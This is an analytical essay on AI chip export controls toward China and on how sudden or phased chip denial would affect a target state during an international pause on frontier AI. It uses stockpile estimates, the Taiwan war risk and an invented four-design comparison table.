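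Company behaviour is less informative about war. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices. The companies may have been buying early or may simply have needed chips. Either way, the bargaining models treat the target as a single actor, whereas in China the government was holding back companies that wanted to hurry.

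Chinese buyers never faced the complete cutoff that the models describe. They had overseas data centres until November 2026, some licensed H200s and a steady supply of smuggled chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China, or about a million H100s if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. China's calm in 2026 may therefore show how a target behaves when it still has some access to chips, rather than when its stockpile is the last of its supply.

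### Taiwan and the widening gap

Some people worry that the controls give China a reason to move against Taiwan sooner. They argue that China's position in computing power gets worse every year, and that its leaders may come to think computing power will decide military strength. A blockade or invasion would then be more likely to succeed soon than in the 2030s. Chip denial also gives China less to lose by attacking, since a war that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt the coalition more than it would hurt China, which already can't buy the best accelerators those factories make.

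The first step of the argument is well supported. Epoch AI expects the gap between the best Nvidia and Huawei chips to grow to about 17.5 times on paper in 2027, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. It projects that Chinese memory production will shrink Nvidia's lead in usable HBM from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but that Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

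The November rule adds to the argument because it could leave Chinese companies with less to lose in a war with the United States. They stood to lose their overseas computing power, nearly a third of their total, in any such war, but if the rule works, they will already have lost most of it.

But destroying TSMC would hurt China more than the argument implies. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC makes processors for the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi. Without TSMC, those orders would go to SMIC, leaving it less capacity for AI chips. They also believe that TSMC still makes Huawei's networking chips and data-centre processors, ordered through shell companies. Chinese AI therefore depends on Taiwan even though China is barred from buying Nvidia's best chips.

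The second step is the weak one. If Beijing had thought that computing power would soon decide the military balance, it probably would not have left H200s in Hong Kong and told companies to run their models on slower chips. Its choices in 2026 suggest that it valued a domestic chip industry in the 2030s more than extra computing power now. That could change quickly if AI systems turned out to have a decisive military use, and the import limits are not evidence of what the Chinese army believes.

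China's not having attacked Taiwan is weak evidence that chip controls have not raised the risk of war. Suppose the yearly risk was 1% without the controls and they tripled it to 3%. The chance of getting through the four years since October 2022 without a war would be 96% in the first case and 89% in the second, so four peaceful years would barely help distinguish the two. A war would not prove that the controls had raised the risk either, because Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before anyone restricted accelerators and would have other reasons to fight.

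China's case also shows only gradual denial, one of the two paths a coalition must choose between. Nobody knows what Beijing would have done if the United States had cut off all chips, memory and chipmaking machines at once in 2022. A complete cutoff might have provoked Beijing when it had no substitutes, or left it too weak to do anything but bargain. The closest thing to a test is the H20 ban, but it covered one product and Washington reversed it within months.

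If China faces a deadline, these estimates put it nearer the end of the decade than 2026. CXMT and YMTC will have used up their reserve of ASML machines by about 2029. Lin expects Chinese machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity, and Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. If the Chinese government had counted on domestic machines, it would then have to admit, with little warning, that its memory makers could no longer expand as planned.

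## Sudden and phased denial compared for a temporary pause

When the coalition has halted its own AI development, the target has less reason to fear falling behind and a better chance of overtaking the coalition. A sudden cutoff therefore suits a temporary pause better than a phase-down, which would leave the target with more chips. The choice matters most for states with a mid-sized AI industry, because a small industry could not catch up under either approach and a very large one probably could under both. Either way, the target will be less alarmed if it believes that supply will return, but the pause proposals of 2025 and 2026 give it little reason to believe that.

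### A frontier that stands still

A target's position worsens after a cutoff mostly because the coalition keeps building. If the coalition stops training more capable models and limits its own hardware, most of that decline stops. The target still has fewer chips than it wanted, but its rivals are no longer increasing their lead.

The halt also gives the target a chance to catch up and pull ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a state seven months behind kept working at full speed during a 24-month pause, it would catch up in month 7 and have 17 months left to pull ahead. At a third of that speed, it would catch up in month 21. A state two years behind would catch up only at the end of the pause, and only if losing its chip supply did not slow it at all.

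To catch up, the target would have to match the best models that already exist, which is much harder than exceeding the limit on new ones. Scher and colleagues would ban members from training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, but members could keep using stronger models they had trained before the agreement.

A coalition that only slowed its AI development would ease the target's fear much less than one that paused. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he expects progress to still seem fast. He also favours tighter chip controls. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for a coalition of democracies that would share chip supply chains and keep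 adversaries out of them. A target of that policy would lose chips while the coalition's models kept improving, much as China does now. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get limits that bind both countries.

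### How many chips it takes to catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, under assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. That is about 12,000 H100-days, where one H100-day is the work one H100 does in a day.

Recent frontier training runs are thousands of times larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 25,000 GPUs, and the largest American runs it describes at about 100,000. For 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* measures a current run by what a single American data centre contributes to it, using a gigawatt-scale site as its example. Such a site could hold about 700,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. A run that used the whole site for three months would take 63 million H100-days, or about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. This is only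 a rough guide, because a real site would use newer chips and might divide its time between several projects.

On paper, China has enough chips to match it. The smuggling estimates in *Diversion and resale* imply that China had a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026. A quarter of that total could complete the run in three months.

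CSIS argues that the national total matters less than whether one laboratory can gather enough chips for one project. It thinks China can probably already assemble 100,000 GPUs and could later reach 300,000 to 500,000. Its count of China's accelerators, 4.6 million by the end of 2025, was too high. It expected 1.9 million sales of the H20 and a similar chip, but China had only about a million H20s when Washington stopped the sales. It also expected Huawei to make 1.9 million Ascends over two years, whereas Patel and colleagues estimated 1.3 million. Correcting both reduces the count to about 3.1 million, still ample for one large project.

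Those chips would be hard to use together. In a run with tens of thousands of accelerators, the chips sit idle part of the time while they wait for data from one another. According to Epoch AI, Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one high-speed system, whereas Nvidia links 72. But China's stock mixes H800s, H20s and several kinds of Ascend, and no laboratory could easily use them all in the same run.

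China could therefore rush its own effort during a pause, which is a good reason for a coalition to want China as a member. MIRI considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

A smaller state outside the coalition would need about 86,000 H100s to complete the 2026-size run in 24 months, with every chip working on it from the first day. It could manage with fewer if it waited for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a state with 57,000 H100s could wait 13 months, train for 11 and finish as the pause ended. With fewer chips, it could not finish in time no matter when it started.

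The threefold trend probably overstates what such a state could achieve, because laboratories with abundant chips produced it. MIRI expects a state short of computing power to need many years of research to cancel the coalition's hardware advantage. MIRI's plan would also forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or publishing the relevant research anywhere in the world. These figures cover only one final run, and a laboratory trying to overtake the frontier would need many more chips for experiments.

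Chips hold their value much better during a pause than in a race. At the 9% yearly failure rate Meta found, a state would still have 83% of its chips working after two years, and the best models abroad would not have improved. A few weeks of extra buying could therefore decide whether a state can catch up.

### The coalition's strongest moment

Krainin's condition for war depends on what the coalition could take at its strongest, even if that strength is brief. In his example, the coalition has a one-in-three chance of winning today. If denial raised that chance to 65% after two years, the target would have a reason to fight at the start of the pause, even if the chance fell back to one in three as soon as supply resumed. If the chance instead rose to 55% and stayed there permanently, the target would have no such reason.

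At two years, the condition holds once the coalition's chance passes about 63%, barely above the 61% for a one-year shift. Shortening the pause therefore does not by itself make a deep disadvantage tolerable. However, the model assumes that the peak lasts long enough for the coalition to fight. A disadvantage of a few weeks would hardly matter, because no government could prepare and win a war in that time.

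A longer pause matters mainly because it gives the target's disadvantage more time to grow. If the coalition stopped training new models but kept adding hardware at the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would have about three times its original computing power after one year and eleven times after two, while the target's stock shrank. The coalition would be strongest just after the pause, when it could use all of that hardware.

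A published end date could make this worse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that developers who are confident a limit will expire can use the time before then to prepare for a larger effort. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing council cap yearly chip production, so that members could replace ageing chips and expand modestly but not stockpile. They propose the cap to stop members from leaving the agreement and racing ahead. The cap would also reassure a state outside the agreement, probably more than a promise about dates would, because it limits how strong the coalition can become.

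If the target is gaining strength, the coalition is the side with a reason to attack. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows members to use cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes against any state credibly working towards superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Chip denial can prevent that crisis by keeping the target too weak to alarm the coalition. McCormack and Pascoe think sanctions in general can prevent war in this way.

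A large stock of chips outside the coalition could also end the pause without any fighting. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a member would typically withdraw because an outside state had acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and was starting to build the data centre. The paper recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make a departing state give up its chip clusters. Under their rules, an outside state with enough chips could train for most of a year before members could legally do the same.

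### Four designs for a 24-month pause

An invented example shows how the pace of denial changes what the target has to work with. Suppose the target has 500,000 H100-class accelerators in use and 120,000 in storage. It planned to install 20,000 imported chips a month, 5,000 of them to replace failed ones. Its banks, hospitals and other ordinary customers need 400,000 chips throughout, and it could put the rest into a rushed effort. By the runway formula, the stored chips would last six months if all imports stopped.

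The coalition chooses one of four designs:

- **Sudden cutoff.** Sales stop on the first day, with no end date.
- **Phase-down.** The coalition announces on the first day that it will cap sales at 15,000 a month after three months, 10,000 after six and 5,000 after nine, then stop them after twelve. The target front-loads by doubling its purchases to 40,000 a month until the first cap.
- **Replacement ration.** The coalition sells 5,000 chips a month throughout, just enough to replace the ones that fail.
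- **Cutoff with a published return.** Sales stop on the first day, but the coalition promises to resume them after month 24 and to sell 40,000 a month until the target has made up what it missed.

In the table, a shortage is any month in which the target cannot install the 20,000 chips it planned. The fourth column shows the total spare computing over the pause, divided by the computing used in the 2026-size run described above, which is 700,000 chips for three months.

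| Design | Months of shortage | Chips held at month 24 | Spare computing, in frontier runs | Greatest pressure to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cutoff | 18 | 500,000 | 1.8 | First six months |
| Phase-down | 7.5 | 710,000 | 3.9 | Months 9 to 12 |
| Replacement ration | 16 | 620,000 | 2.5 | Around month 8 |
| Cutoff with a published return | 18 | 500,000 | 1.8 | First six months, then month 24 |

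Compared with a sudden cutoff, the phase-down cuts the shortage by more than half, but it leaves the target with 210,000 more chips and twice as much spare computing. The target's holdings peak at 770,000 chips between months 9 and 12, when the last and smallest shipments are arriving. It therefore has the most chips available for a risky move when it has almost no trade left to lose.

After a sudden cutoff, the target has the most chips on the first day and fewer every month, so a rushed effort makes the most sense immediately. The target would still need about 11 months of spare computing to equal one frontier run, compared with about seven under the phase-down. Both figures are generous to the target because they count stored chips as ready to use, but the target would need somewhere to install them.

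Under the replacement ration, the target's holdings stay at 620,000 throughout. Its expansion stops in month 8, when its stored chips run out, and its companies will complain. But it is no weaker in month 20 than in month 10, so it gains little by acting early, and it would lose the ration if it did. The drawback is that the target gets 120,000 more chips than it would under a cutoff.

Publishing a return date changes what the target expects after the pause, but not how many chips it receives during it. The target misses 360,000 planned chips, and with deliveries of 40,000 a month it would catch up with its plan 18 months after sales resumed. A patient target that fully believed the date would still expect to keep 92% of the long-term value of its chip trade, not counting the make-up deliveries. If it saw only a 50% chance of sales resuming, it would expect to keep 46%.

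Whether a target can complete a frontier run depends on how many chips it has as well as on the design. If every number in the example except the size of the run shrinks in proportion, a state with fewer than about 130,000 chips in use could not finish a run from its spare computing under any of the designs, and a state with more than about 270,000 could finish one under all of them. Between those sizes, the phase-down would leave the target enough computing but the sudden cutoff would not. Both figures would be lower if algorithms improved or if the government were willing to take chips from its ordinary customers.

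### What the pause proposals would do

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted comes closest to a sudden cutoff with no end date. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. The article on chip sales has no transition period, so denial would begin when the agreement came into force.

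Members would get more time, with 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, with ten days for data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that stages would give states more chances to hide chips. Front-loading creates the same problem outside the coalition.

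Their agreement would have unlimited duration. They suggest that members might lift the restrictions once researchers had been reliably solving alignment problems for years and governments had strong controls against misuse. They think even a five-year pause might be too short. A target that did not intend to join would therefore have to plan for permanent denial.

The target could end the denial by joining, since chip sales between members would normally go ahead. It might also keep some access without joining, because the draft lets outsiders rent chips in members' data centres. Inspectors there would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training, and the members could end the rentals later. Renting suits a temporary pause because it serves the target's hospitals and companies without adding to its stock of chips.

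Other proposals would also make supply depend on inspection. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would track chip production so that only monitored data centres received new chips. A state that accepted monitoring could receive chips throughout the pause.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* is the most specific about how a pause would end. It recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe AI development, followed by a gradual easing of restrictions once members met those conditions. The plan covers only members, and doesn't specify when a state outside the agreement could buy chips again.

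### The case for stopping at once

A pause gives an outsider time to catch up, and a phase-down gives it chips as well. In the example, the 210,000 extra chips bring the target no closer to joining the agreement, but they more than double the number of frontier runs it could attempt. Some of those chips would probably still work years after the pause. Under a sudden cutoff, the target's best moment to gamble is the first day, before it has had time to build data centres for its stored chips or organise a project. A coalition that fears being overtaken is also less likely to attack a state that has fewer chips.

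The best objection to sudden denial is that a coalition negotiating a pause can't surprise anyone. Scher and colleagues expect the agreement they propose to grow out of years of joint declarations, voluntary disclosures, chip tracking and trial inspections. Any government that meant to stay out of the agreement could buy chips during those years. China's buyers needed only press reports and a four-week grace period to stockpile millions of memory stacks.

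The coalition could reduce this problem by limiting sales before it agrees on the rest of the treaty. When talks begin, the chip-making states could hold each buyer to its recent average purchases. In the example, this would have stopped the target from doubling its purchases and stockpiling 60,000 chips. But the chip-making states would have to accept lost sales for a treaty that might never be signed, and their companies would object.

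### The case for phasing

A phase-down gives the target time to see that the coalition has stopped training. Under a sudden cutoff, the target loses its chip supply on the first day, while coalition members have four months just to declare their chips. During those months, the target can't tell a pause from an attempt to weaken it before a race. It would have less reason to suspect such an attempt if the last shipments came after the coalition had shown that its training had stopped. The target could also use the phase-down to decide whether to join, and its companies could adjust without a crisis.

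Proof of a halt reduces the fear that drives preventive war, but the coalition can supply that proof without shipping more chips. It could invite the target's observers to its data centres, although the draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspection rights only to members. It could also rent out monitored computing power, or sell a replacement ration, which would give the target something to lose without adding to its strength. A phase-down calms the target mostly through continued trade and time to check the halt, and a coalition can offer both with a flat ration.

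The phase-down would be better if the target were too small to catch up. A state with 50,000 chips in use would still have far too few for a frontier training run after stockpiling, so the coalition would risk little and might avoid a quarrel. The phase-down would also be better if the coalition needed suppliers who refused to stop sales immediately, since a cutoff that half of them ignored would achieve less than a schedule they all followed.

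### Doubts about the end date

A published plan to restore chip access helps only if the target believes it, and there are good reasons to doubt it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines eight treaties, including the main nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. A fixed term that ends in a vote on renewal is easy to verify, but companies and governments would lobby over the vote, and nobody could know the result in advance.

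The purpose of a pause also makes it hard to promise an unconditional end date. If nobody had learned to build advanced AI safely by month 24, a responsible coalition would extend the pause, and the target would know this from the start. The coalition could more believably promise to resume chip sales to monitored data centres in month 24, even if the limits on training continued. It would give up little safety by keeping this promise, so the target would have more reason to believe it.

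American policy towards China shows that supply can return, but not on a schedule buyers could plan around. Washington reversed its H20 ban within months. When President Trump approved sales of more powerful chips in December 2025, he also asked for a quarter of the revenue, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD. New rules then required buyers to show that they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. A target with that experience would expect the coalition to add conditions when the pause was due to end.

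The coalition could back its promise to resupply by putting assets at stake. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might place key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if a member withdrew. The coalition could similarly store the first few months' chips in a neutral country, with instructions to release them on the published date. The chips would become outdated in storage, though much more slowly than usual if the coalition had also capped its own production.

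### Factories that outlast the pause

A target that loses its imports has more reason to make its own chips, and it will not close the factories when sales resume. Suppose that by month 24 the target in the example makes 10,000 accelerators a month. If the coalition cut off supply again, the same stock of 120,000 would last twelve months instead of six. Each use of chip denial would then make the next one weaker, which matters for a coalition that may need to pause more than once.

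Beijing's rationing of the H200 suggests that resupply would not undo this, because the target's government could still stop its companies from buying the chips. Chinese authorities reportedly also planned to exclude some approved American chips from subsidy programmes, according to FDD.

However, China was trying to build its own AI supply chain long before the United States restricted chips (Carnegie Endowment 2025), so some of the factories that a pause seemed to cause would have been built anyway. A state with no chip industry could hardly build one in 24 months, and investors who believed that chip sales would resume as announced would hesitate to pay for a factory that would open just as better foreign chips came back. The risk that a pause leads to new factories is therefore greatest when the target already has a chip industry and a government determined to protect it.

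This risk depends more on what the coalition sells during a phase-down than on how long the phase-down lasts, because machines bought in the first year could go on making chips after the pause. Scher and colleagues would normally let chip sales between members go ahead, but would require the whole governing council to agree to sales of chipmaking machines, because they worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The same reasoning applies to non-members, so a coalition that phases out chip sales should still stop selling and servicing the machines on the first day.
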